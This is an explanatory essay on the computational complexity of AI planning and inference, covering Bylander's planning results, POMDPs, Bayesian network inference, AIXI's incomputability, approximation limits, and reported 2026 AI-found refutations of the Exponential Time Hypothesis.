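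Any setting that satisfies the formula gives a plan. For *x* on, *y* off and *z* on, the planner first makes *x*-on, *y*-off and *z*-on true. It then uses *x*-on to reach *C*₁, *y*-off to reach *C*₂ and *z*-on to reach *C*₃. The plan takes six actions.

Conversely, any plan that reaches the goal gives a satisfying setting. No action makes a fact false, so once *x*-on is true, *x*-off can never become true, and vice versa. The plan therefore uses at most one value of each variable. The setting gives each variable that value, or either value if the plan uses neither. Every *C* fact became true because of one of the values used in the plan, so every clause is satisfied.

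No setting satisfies all eight possible clauses that mention *x*, *y* and *z* once each, because every setting breaks exactly one of them. If the formula contains all eight, the planner can reach any seven of the goal facts but never all eight.

A formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses becomes a planning problem with 2*v* + *c* facts and 2*v* + 3*c* actions, so the translation is fast enough to count as a reduction.

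### Why planning is harder still when actions can undo things

In the worked example, a plan never needs more actions than there are facts, because facts stay true once they become true. A plan is therefore a short certificate, and this restricted problem is NP-complete. If actions can make facts false again, the shortest plan may need far more actions than there are facts. One example is a row of 30 switches that all start off. You can turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. Turning on all 30 means stepping through the 30-digit binary numbers in order, which takes 2^30 − 1 moves, more than a billion. This puzzle is easy to analyse, but its solution is far too long to serve as a certificate.

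Planning still needs only a modest amount of memory. To decide whether a plan of at most *N* actions leads from one state to another, an algorithm can try every state as the halfway point and check each half the same way, reusing the first half's memory for the second. A plan without repeated states has fewer than 2^*n* actions, so about *n* rounds of halving are enough. The algorithm takes a huge amount of time, but it uses little enough memory to put the problem in PSPACE.

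To prove the other direction, Bylander encodes a computer with limited memory as a planning problem. Some facts record the symbol in each memory cell, others record the machine's position and internal state, and a few actions carry out each step of the program. The goal is reachable exactly when the program halts and outputs "yes". A planner that could quickly solve every instance could therefore quickly predict the result of any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory.

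Bylander notes that the result doesn't depend on how the planner works, such as whether it is reactive or hierarchical. He sets heuristics aside but accepts that they are valid when partial or approximate solutions are enough. He also describes David Chapman's proof that planning in a more expressive language is undecidable, and a later result that this is true only if the language can refer to infinitely many objects.

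Bylander also found easier cases, and some are easy only if any plan will do. In the blocks world, a robot rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. It can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. In an even simpler case, actions have no preconditions and each makes three facts true. Finding a plan is then trivial, but deciding whether *k* actions are enough is NP-complete. Premise 2 is true for these problems only because premise 1 requires the best plan, whereas in unrestricted planning it is hard to find any plan.

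### Planning when actions have uncertain results

If actions can fail, we can ask whether some plan reaches the goal with probability greater than a threshold θ. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that the answer depends on what kind of plan the agent may use. A plan can be a fixed sequence of actions, it can have branches, such as "dig up to three times, stopping when a moat appears, then build", or it can also contain loops. In the sand castle example, this branching plan succeeds with probability 15/32, slightly more than digging exactly twice and then building, and it needs fewer digs on average.

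Describing the results requires two more complexity classes, *PP* and *NP^PP*. A typical problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables satisfy the formula. A typical problem in NP^PP, which Littman and colleagues call E-MAJSAT, is to decide whether the first *k* variables can be set so that more than half of all settings of the others satisfy the formula. Both classes contain NP and lie within PSPACE.

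| Plans allowed | States listed one by one | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| Any policy that stops after polynomially many steps | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Short plans that may loop | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Short plans without loops | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

"Short" means no longer than the description of the problem. Of the entries outside P, only the EXP-complete one is provably intractable.

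When the states are listed explicitly, requiring a short plan makes the problem harder. With an unrestricted policy, the planner can choose the best action for each state separately, which is why working backwards succeeds. A short plan may have to use the same action in many different states, and finding the best such plan is NP-hard. When the problem is described compactly, the limit makes it easier, because an unrestricted policy might take exponential space to write down.

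When a planning problem is described compactly, even checking a plan is hard. Deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions succeeds with probability greater than θ is PP-complete, because chance events can combine in exponentially many ways. In practice, an engineer would simulate the plan. About 20,000 runs are enough to estimate its success rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, but not to determine whether a rate very close to θ is above or below it.

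### Planning without seeing the whole state

A robot with a camera can't see behind a closed door. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, models this kind of limit by extending a Markov decision process so that the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. The agent's best action may then depend on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, a ten-step policy has to specify an action for 1,023 situations. If there are two possible actions, there are about 9 × 10^307 such policies.

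The finite-horizon problem is to decide whether any policy has an expected reward above a given threshold. The input lists the states, actions, observations and probabilities, and the number of steps is no larger than the length of the input. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. The states are listed one by one, so the difficulty comes from limited observation alone. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is only NP-complete, because a policy is then just a sequence of actions.

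Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered an agent whose designers can spend unlimited time on precomputation. The agent then has only polynomial time and memory for choosing its actions. They show that, most likely, no such agent can follow an optimal policy in general. So moving work from the moment of decision to an earlier training phase doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty.

Planning is somewhat easier when the policy must have a small description, but finding the best such policy is still NP^PP-complete, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*. Planning is harder when several agents share a goal but each sees something different. This problem is provably intractable, even over a limited number of steps.

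Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with probability greater than a given threshold. They adapted an older result about *probabilistic finite automata*, machines that move randomly among finitely many states in response to each input symbol. The input string corresponds to the plan, and the machine's chance of ending in an accepting state is the plan's chance of success.

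Problems about a model with finitely many states can be undecidable because the model's probabilities can store an unlimited amount of information. Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and starts in A. When it reads 1, it moves from A to B with probability 1/2, or stays in B if it is already there. When it reads 0, it moves from B to A with probability 1/2, or stays in A if it is already there. After it reads 1, 0, 1, its chance of being in B is 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. Longer strings give longer binary fractions, with the latest symbol first, so this one probability records every symbol the machine has read. Blondel and Canterini proved that several problems about such automata are undecidable even when the numbers of states and input symbols are fixed.

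Madani and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that discount future rewards, but for them only the exact comparison with a threshold is undecidable. If each step's reward counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, everything after the first 90 steps makes up less than 1 per cent of the greatest possible total. A planner can ignore those later steps and find a policy within that margin of the best, though this may take a very long time.

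### Inference

Planning needs beliefs about the world, and forming them can also be hard. A *Bayesian network* describes the probabilities of many variables compactly by giving each variable a small table that shows how its probability depends on a few others, called its parents. The inference problem is to compute the probability of one variable given the observed values of some others.

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The formula from the planning example shows why. We can encode it as a network in which *x*, *y* and *z* are fair coins and each clause has a variable that is true exactly when the clause is satisfied. A chain of further variables checks whether all the clauses so far are true. Each variable in the chain has only two parents, so the network stays about as small as the formula.

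Five of the eight settings satisfy the formula, so the last variable in the chain is true with probability 5/8. For any formula with *v* variables, this probability is the number of satisfying settings divided by 2^*v*. It is greater than zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so an algorithm that computed it quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Exact inference has to count solutions, not just decide whether one exists. Such counting problems form the class #P, and Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is among the hardest of them. Littman and colleagues explain that #P and PP are roughly equally powerful, because a machine with instant answers to questions from one could efficiently solve the problems in the other. Updating beliefs on evidence also involves counting. If you learn that the last variable is true, the probability that *x* is on falls from 1/2 to 2/5, because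 *x* is on in two of the five satisfying settings. But exact inference on networks shaped like trees takes only polynomial time.

An agent may also have to act before it has finished learning how the world works. Safra and Tennenholtz (1994), in *On Planning while Learning*, study an agent that has a list of possible rules for its environment and wants a plan that reaches the goal whichever rules are correct. In one example, a doctor treats a trauma patient without knowing the injury. Each treatment may reveal something about the injury, but it may also make recovery impossible. In general, finding a plan that works under all the possible rules is PSPACE-hard. If the states and possible rules are both few enough to list, a short plan exists whenever any plan does, and a computer can check it quickly, but finding it still appears to be intractable.

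### Universal agents

AIXI considers every computable environment, so its difficulty goes beyond the classes above. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) measure this difficulty by the kind of algorithm that could compute or approach AIXI's actions. A function is *computable* if some program always stops with the right answer. It is *limit computable* if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even though nobody may know when that has happened. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is limit computable. You can run the program and answer "it never stops" until it does, then switch to "it stops". The answer changes at most once, but waiting longer can't confirm that "it never stops" is final.

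Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal computer its definition uses. If some program did compute AIXI's actions, there would be a computable environment that runs this program to predict AIXI's next action. This environment gives no reward until the agent does something other than the predicted action, and then gives full reward forever.

AIXI considers this environment, so the environment has some positive weight *w*. In it, AIXI takes the action the program computes every time and receives no reward. AIXI learns to predict this, and its expected reward from continuing eventually falls below *w*. But deviating has an expected reward of at least *w*, because this environment would then give full reward. Since AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

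Leike and Hutter give two reasons why AIXI isn't even limit computable by default. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either will do, but detecting that they are equal is harder than finding the larger of two different values. The second is that an older definition of AIXI counts only rewards from futures that go on forever. In their example of how badly this can go, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the world continues with no further rewards. An agent that follows the older definition takes the tiny reward.

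Both problems can be fixed. If the agent counts all the rewards it receives and only needs to come within some margin ε of the best expected reward, its actions are limit computable. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, since no ordinary program could approximate an agent without it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another limit-computable agent, whose average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks towards zero over time.

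Allowing a margin of ε doesn't always make AIXI computable, though. Leike and Hutter construct universal computers for which no program can compute even ε-optimal actions. Their stronger claim, that even ε-optimal AIXI isn't limit computable under the older definition, also relies on a specially constructed universal computer. If an agent already knows its environment, ε-optimal actions are computable as long as the environment is computable and never ends and the discounting is computable. So near-optimal action is incomputable for a universal agent because the agent is uncertain which environment it is in. None of these results bounds how long the computation takes when an answer is computable.

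### Which designs inherit which results

A hardness theorem applies to a design only if the design must solve every instance of the theorem's problem, or of another problem at least as hard. Leike and Hutter proved that the ideal AIXI is incomputable, but their result doesn't apply to AIXItl, which is computable. None of these theorems shows that AIXItl's factor of 2^*l* is unavoidable.

The world model in LeCun's planner is a neural network, which can compactly represent the actions in the worked example, with the cost equal to the number of unsatisfied clauses at the end. Finding the plan with the lowest predicted cost is therefore NP-hard for such networks in general. If the predictions are deterministic and the plan is short, the problem isn't much harder than that, because running the network forward gives a plan's predicted cost. Random outcomes make the problem harder, as Littman and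 colleagues showed, and a robot that also has to decide what to look at next faces a POMDP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis' result on precomputation makes it unlikely that LeCun's reactive policy could be both fast and optimal on every POMDP.

A language model that searches software for security holes is solving a problem like planning. The actions are the attacker's inputs, and the goal is a state that the software should never reach. Declaring the software secure amounts to saying that no plan exists, and Bylander proved that deciding this kind of question is PSPACE-complete.

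The hardness results for inference also apply to Scientist AI. If its theories can include arbitrary Bayesian networks, computing its weighted average over them exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a Boolean formula. The more cautious guardrail resembles E-MAJSAT because it chooses a plausible theory and then checks whether enough of the possible outcomes under that theory are harmful. That problem is NP^PP-hard in its general form, so in the worst case the cautious guardrail seems to be at least as hard to compute as the weighted average.

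## What the hardness results assume, and the 2026 challenge to one of them

Bylander proved that unrestricted planning is PSPACE-complete, but no one has proved that it takes more than polynomial time. Most theorems about planning and inference only place a problem in a complexity class. Showing that the problem is intractable requires a further claim, usually unproved, and premise 2 of the hardness argument is only as secure as that claim.

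### Which results need an unproved assumption

No algorithm can solve an undecidable problem, whether or not P equals NP. EXP-complete problems are also provably outside P, by an argument much like the one Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. Suppose a procedure takes the text of any program, runs the program on that text for 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. This procedure takes roughly exponential time. If a polynomial-time program always gave the same answers as the procedure, its text could be padded with enough comments for 2^*n* to exceed its running time. The procedure would then run the program to completion on its own text and give the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. So some problem in EXP is outside P, and therefore the EXP-complete problems are too.

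The other results are conditional.

| Assumption | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| None | AIXI is incomputable. Finding the best unrestricted policy from a compact description is intractable if actions have uncertain results. |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Unrestricted planning and planning in a finite-horizon POMDP are intractable. |
| P ≠ PP | Exact inference in Bayesian networks is intractable. |
| P ≠ NP | Finding short plans and shortest rounds is intractable. |
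| ETH | Solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. |

Each assumption implies all those above it, so results that rely only on assumptions near the top are safer. The last assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is the riskiest.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis adds

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the ETH in 1999. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) state it as the claim that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on *n* variables in *O*(2^(ε*n*)) time, meaning within a fixed multiple of 2^(ε*n*) steps. The hypothesis allows algorithms that are faster than trying all 2^*n* settings, and researchers had long known some that take about 1.31^*n* steps, or 2^(0.39*n*). But it implies that such improvements can't bring the constant in the exponent arbitrarily close to zero.

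P ≠ NP implies much less. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT but allows one that takes 2^√*n* steps. With 1,000 variables, that would be about 3 billion steps, or three seconds on a computer that runs a billion steps a second. We therefore can't infer much from NP-hardness alone about how long the best algorithm takes, which is why theorists wanted a stronger assumption.

Lower bounds based on the ETH carry over to other problems through reductions, but they weaken as the reduction makes the problem larger. Bylander's planning problem has 2*v* + *c* facts for a formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses. Sparsification lets theorists concentrate on formulas in which *c* is at most a fixed multiple of *v*, so the number of facts is also proportional to *v*. The ETH therefore implies that planning takes time exponential in the number of facts, even for these simple problems.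 If the delivery robot's *n* stops are points on a plane and it travels in straight lines, the reduction from 3-SAT squares the size. The ETH then rules out only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*.

### The announcements of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved the ETH. According to Enter.co, OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic's announcement followed OpenAI's within hours, and that its model had found a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October.

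Brunner and colleagues give the same bound for both algorithms. For formulas with any fixed number of switches per clause, they count the satisfying settings in

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

time. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for every ε > 0 it eventually falls below ε*n*, and that is enough to refute the ETH. Counting the solutions also answers whether there are any. The same algorithms would compute exact probabilities in the Bayesian networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, where inference amounts to counting.

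Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of the methods in OpenAI's paper with a small example. Take the clauses (*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*). Five of the eight settings of the variables satisfy both. The clauses share *y*, so a computer can't just count the solutions of each separately and multiply. The algorithm therefore replaces *y* in the second clause with the blend (1 − *T*)*y* + *Tz*, where *T* is a number it can vary. It writes each clause as an expression that equals 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not, multiplies the two expressions, and adds up the results over all eight settings. The total is 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second clause depends only on *z*, so the two clauses can be counted separately and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, and following the line back to *T* = 0 gives 5, the correct count.

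For a large formula, the total is a more complicated polynomial in *T*. The algorithm computes its value and rates of change at a few points where the formula almost splits into small groups of variables, then reconstructs the value at *T* = 0. The groups still affect each other through a few summary numbers, such as how many variables in a group are on, and the algorithm tries every combination of these numbers. Smaller groups require more summary numbers, and fewer points require more rates of change. OpenAI's proof balances the group size against the number of points so that the running time is subexponential. Another method in the paper, which combines small tables of numbers along a network, gives the slightly better bound above.

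### Who has checked the proofs

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker bound than its paper claims, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n* (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The weaker bound would still refute the ETH. But Lean only checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions supplied, so people have to judge whether those definitions match what theorists mean by 3-SAT and running time.

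Alkan (2026) reports in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* that volunteers have rerun both companies' Lean proofs with independent checkers. Neither company had formalised the step from its own model of a computer to a standard one. Outside researchers did this in Lean between 2 and 5 November.

Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising a public examination of the proofs with Ryan Williams of MIT. Williams had long doubted the hypothesis and told AFP, in an interview in The Standard, that he felt vindicated. The three have warned against treating their participation as certification. OpenAI agreed to their request to publish its raw data. The three still had to confirm that the formal definitions match the textbook ETH and check the sharper bound in OpenAI's paper. They had given no verdict by 7 November, when Alkan's article appeared, and Eurasia Review still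 described the results as claims in December.

Brunner and colleagues already write that the ETH is false, whereas Dias and Lima assume OpenAI's proofs are correct without assessing them. The refutation is probably correct, but the reviewers have not confirmed it. Two nearly identical proofs could share a mistake, so the machine checks are better evidence than the agreement between the companies.

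### Subexponential algorithms can still be hopelessly slow

An algorithm that takes 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps is subexponential, because *n*/log₂ *n* is a shrinking fraction of *n* as *n* grows. With 1,000 variables it would still take about 10^30 steps, or 50 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

The claimed bound is far worse at that size. If the constant hidden in the *O* were 1, with natural logarithms, the bound for 1,000 variables would be about 10^221 steps, while the older algorithms that take about 1.31^*n* steps would need about 10^117. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 3, the claimed bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10^126 variables. They also trace the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and find that it guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only once the number of variables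 and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that even improved versions of Anthropic's approach gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

Later algorithms may be better. Impagliazzo told AFP that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough, though he expects no immediate consequences for most people.

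### What changes if the hypothesis is false

The claimed running time is much more than polynomial, so P versus NP stays open. The reductions that prove NP-hardness and PSPACE-completeness don't use the ETH, so those results stand, and so does premise 2 for any design that relied on them. But the lower bounds on running time that theorists derived from the ETH lose their support. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed the ETH, according to GeekWeek.

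A bound may still hold if the assumption behind it fails. Brunner and colleagues prove versions of many such bounds from an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. They show that it is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in *O*(2^(*n*^(1−ε))) time. The hypothesis would rule out the 2^√*n* algorithm but not the ones announced in October. For the robot's round on a plane, it would rule out an exponent of *n*^0.49, or of *n* to any other power below 1/2, which is almost as strong as the old bound.

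Some of the old bounds would be false, however. Cluster Editing is the problem of turning a network into separate groups, with all the points in a group linked to each other, by adding or removing at most *k* links. The ETH implied that no algorithm could solve it in time subexponential in *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to build such an algorithm from a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT. Other problems don't benefit in any obvious way. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points of a network must be connected to each other. The natural way to write this condition as a formula takes about *n* log *n* variables, so the claimed bound is no longer subexponential in *n*.

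### Bayesian networks and treewidth

An important result about the structure that makes inference easy would lose its support. A network's *treewidth* measures how far it is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a grid of *k* × *k* points has treewidth *k*. Exact inference in a Bayesian network is fast when the treewidth is small.

In 2010 Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag proved a converse in "The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks". They measure the treewidth *w* after linking each variable to its parents and the parents to one another. In essence, they show that if the ETH is true, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can run in *N*^(*o*(*w*/log *w*)) time, where *N* is the size of the network. The exponent of *N* must therefore grow almost in proportion to the treewidth. So a designer could not find another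 network shape, far from a tree, that makes exact inference easy whatever probabilities the network contains.

If the ETH is false, this theorem is still correct, but it no longer rules anything out. That doesn't give anyone a fast inference algorithm, and exact inference is still NP-hard. A weaker form of the theorem probably still holds. In 2007 Martin Grohe proved a similar result about constraint puzzles, which are closely related to inference. Assuming only that FPT ≠ W[1], he showed that these puzzles can't all be solved in polynomial time if their treewidth is unlimited. Roughly, the assumption means that finding *k* people who all know each other among *n* people takes time proportional to a power of *n* that grows with *k*. Refuting the ETH doesn't refute this assumption, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses it as an alternative basis for lower bounds. The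 weaker theorem lacks the original's estimate of how quickly the power must grow.

### If P equalled NP

On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs don't settle whether P ≠ NP, but according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. We can still separate the designs that only NP-hardness obstructs from those with deeper problems by supposing that P = NP, and that someone finds an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about *n*² steps.

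If each action has only one possible result, short plans would become easy to find, including those with the lowest cost, because a proposed short plan can be checked quickly. LeCun's planner could find the plan with the lowest predicted cost, to any useful precision, as long as its model predicts a single result for each action.

Learning by searching for small programs would become practical too. The new algorithm could find the shortest program that reproduces a record of observations within a set number of steps, without trying programs one by one as Levin search does. AIXItl would benefit even more. A program, a proof that it never overstates its reward and a record of its run form a certificate for the reward it claims. The machine could therefore find the highest certified claim without running all 2^*l* programs, and the search for proofs would also be fast if the proofs weren't too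 long. A Gödel machine could find any useful rewrite that had a reasonably short proof.

Scientist AI would get good approximate probabilities. In 1983 Larry Stockmeyer showed that a randomised algorithm with instant answers to NP questions can estimate in polynomial time how many solutions a formula has, to within any chosen percentage. A posterior probability is a ratio of two such counts, with each solution weighted by its probability, so Scientist AI could estimate it to within one per cent of its true value, provided its theories were quick to evaluate. In the chemical process example, the guardrail would no longer miss the unlikely theory that accounts for most of the danger. It could still fail if the right theory wasn't among those it considered.

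Even if P = NP, AIXI would still be incomputable, and no algorithm would solve every infinite-horizon POMDP. The EXP-complete problems would also remain intractable, because P ≠ EXP is a theorem. Exact counting and the PSPACE-complete problems might too, since nobody has shown that P = NP would make them easy. A fast algorithm for NP only helps with problems whose solutions have short certificates, and puzzles like the row of 30 switches have no short solution. A robot deciding where to look next might therefore still face an intractable problem.

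## Whether settling for near-optimal answers removes the hardness

When finding the best plan is intractable, designers can look instead for a fast algorithm with an approximation guarantee. According to Premise 4 of the hardness argument, neither such an algorithm nor any heuristic gives good enough answers on the hard instances. For algorithms with guarantees, that claim is false for some problems and can be proved for others, assuming P ≠ NP. Knowing only that a problem is NP-hard isn't enough to tell whether the claim holds for it.

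### What a guarantee can promise

An algorithm has an *additive error* of at most *k* if its answer is never more than *k* units worse than the best. For route planning, keeping the additive error within a fixed limit is as hard as finding the shortest round. Suppose all distances are whole numbers and an algorithm always gets within 10 units of the shortest round. We can make it find the shortest round by multiplying every distance by 11 before running it. Any two rounds of different length then differ by at least 11 units, so an answer within 10 units of the shortest must be the shortest.

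An *approximation ratio* compares an answer with the best one by dividing their values, so changing the units doesn't affect it. A ratio of 3/2 means a cost is at most 3/2 times the minimum, and a ratio of 7/8 means a reward is at least 7/8 of the maximum.

An *approximation scheme* lets the user choose any relative error ε greater than zero and runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε. It can still be slow, since a scheme that takes *n*^(1/ε) steps needs *n*^100 steps for an error of one per cent. In a *fully polynomial* scheme, the running time is also polynomial in 1/ε, so extra accuracy takes fairly little additional time.

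### Packing parcels and planning routes

All four problems in this table are NP-hard to solve exactly.

| Problem | Best guarantee known in polynomial time | What is impossible if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most valuable load under a weight limit (knapsack) | Any error above zero | An exact answer |
| Shortest round, straight lines on a plane | Any error above zero | An exact answer |
| Shortest round, no detour shorter than the direct way (metric) | Slightly under 3/2 | A ratio below 123/122 |
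| Shortest round, arbitrary distances | No constant ratio | Any constant ratio |

Knapsack is easy to approximate because rounding the values loses little. A computer can consider one parcel at a time and record the lightest load for every possible total value. This is slow only when the values are large numbers. Suppose there are 100 parcels, each light enough to carry alone, and the most valuable is worth 1,000,000 cents. Rounding every value down to a multiple of 100 cents leaves at most about a million possible totals, so the calculation takes about 100 million steps. The rounding loses less than 100 cents per parcel, or less than 10,000 cents in total. The best load is worth at least 1,000,000 cents, so the error is under one per cent. Reducing the error to under a tenth of a per cent takes ten times as many steps.

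For metric routes, the robot's planner can start with a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network that connects all the places, which is easy to find. The tree is no longer than the shortest round trip, because removing one leg from that trip leaves a network that still connects every place. The lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explain that following every branch of the tree twice, but skipping places already visited, gives a round trip at most twice as long as the shortest one.

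Nicos Christofides and Anatoly Serdyukov improved this to 3/2 in the 1970s. A robot that uses each branch only once gets stuck at places where an odd number of branches meet. Their algorithm pairs up these places and links each pair, keeping the total length of the links as small as possible. The shortest round also passes through these places, and linking alternate neighbours along it gives two possible pairings. Together the two pairings are no longer than the round, so the shorter one is at most half the round's length.

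More than forty years later, Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2020), in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*, lowered the ratio to 3/2 − ε, for a constant ε greater than 10^−36. If a round were as long as the observable universe is wide, 10^−36 of its length would be about a nanometre. Their algorithm picks its tree at random, with probabilities taken from a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractions of legs. The bound applies to the algorithm's average result. They know of no example where that average exceeds 4/3 of the minimum, so the method may be much better than the proof shows.

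If distances in the travelling salesman problem can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a constant ratio of the shortest unless P = NP. The proof uses a related NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a tour can visit any given number of places once each and return to the start using only roads, when only some pairs of places are joined by one. With 30 places, the distance can be set to 1 for each pair joined by a road and 3,000 for every other pair. If a tour using only roads exists, its length is 30, so an algorithm with a ratio of 100 must return a tour no longer than 3,000. If none exists, every tour is at least 3,029 long. The length of the returned tour therefore shows whether a tour using only roads exists. The same argument rules out any other constant ratio if the distance between places without a road is made large enough.

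This proof depends on the rule that the robot may not pass through a place twice. If the robot may revisit places, the planner can replace each distance with the length of the shortest path between the two places, which makes the problem metric. This small change in the task allows a guaranteed approximation ratio below 3/2, where before there was no useful guarantee.

### The PCP theorem

Proving that near-optimal answers are hard to compute is more difficult than proving that exact ones are. The reduction behind the Cook–Levin theorem may turn a "no" instance into a formula where some assignment satisfies all but one clause. An algorithm that satisfies 99 per cent of the clauses couldn't be used to distinguish such a formula from a satisfiable one.

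The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), proved in 1992, creates a gap between the two cases. The usual certificate for a 3-SAT formula is a list of switch positions, and spot-checking it is nearly useless, because a single broken clause among a million makes it wrong. According to the theorem, every NP problem also has certificates in a longer format, still of polynomial length, that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits, and the number of bits doesn't grow with the certificate. If the answer is "yes", a correctly written certificate always passes. If the answer is "no", any supposed certificate fails at least half the time, so twenty independent checks let a false one through less than once in a million tries.

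To turn this into a result about approximation, we can write each check the checker might make as a fixed number of three-switch clauses, say 50, with the certificate's bits as the main switches. There are only polynomially many checks. If the original answer is "yes", some setting satisfies every clause. If it is "no", every setting fails at least half the checks, and each failed check breaks at least one of its 50 clauses, so at least one per cent of all the clauses are broken. A fast algorithm that always came within less than one per cent of the maximum could therefore tell the two cases apart, and so solve every problem in NP.

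MAX-3-SAT is the problem of setting true/false variables to satisfy as many of a formula's clauses as possible. If each clause contains three different variables, it fails under only one of their eight settings, so setting every variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, or 700 out of 800. An algorithm can guarantee at least that many by setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied clauses if the rest are set at random. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas in which all the clauses can be satisfied together, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

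Whether 700 clauses are enough depends on what they represent. If they are customers' preferences about delivery times, the result may be excellent, but if they are safety requirements, a plan that breaks 100 of them is worthless. Giving the important clauses more weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 80 safety requirements are worth 100 points each and 720 preferences are worth one point each, for a total of 8,720. An algorithm that guarantees 7/8 of the total can lose 1,090 points, so it may break ten safety requirements, and larger weights don't reduce that number.

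The 7/8 threshold also applies to planning. In the translation based on Bylander's proof, each clause becomes a goal, and a plan can reach a given number of goals exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies that many clauses. So it is NP-hard to always find a plan that reaches any fixed fraction of the goals above 7/8, even when some plan reaches all of them.

### Approximate beliefs

For inference in Bayesian networks, the worst case is even less favourable. Answering "1/2" to every question about a probability guarantees an error of at most 1/2. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing any smaller fixed error is NP-hard for a probability given some evidence. According to Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the result holds even with only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable.

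A simple network shows how this can happen. Take a formula with *n* switches and make each switch a fair coin. Add another coin, *Y*, and ten extra coins. A variable *E* is true in two cases:

- *Y* is heads and the switches satisfy the formula;
- *Y* is tails, every switch is on and all ten extra coins are heads.

Suppose we learn that *E* is true. If the formula has no solution, *Y* must be tails. If it has at least one, heads is at least 1,024 times as likely as tails, so *Y* is heads with probability at least 0.999. An estimate within 0.49 of the true probability of heads would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

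The hardness here depends on evidence. Without it, a computer can run the network forward many times and count how often the event occurs. Kwisthout notes that the number of runs needed for a given additive error doesn't depend on the network's size. With evidence, the simplest method discards every run that doesn't match what was observed. In the example, if the formula has 50 switches and no solution, *E* is true only about once in 2 × 10^18 runs.

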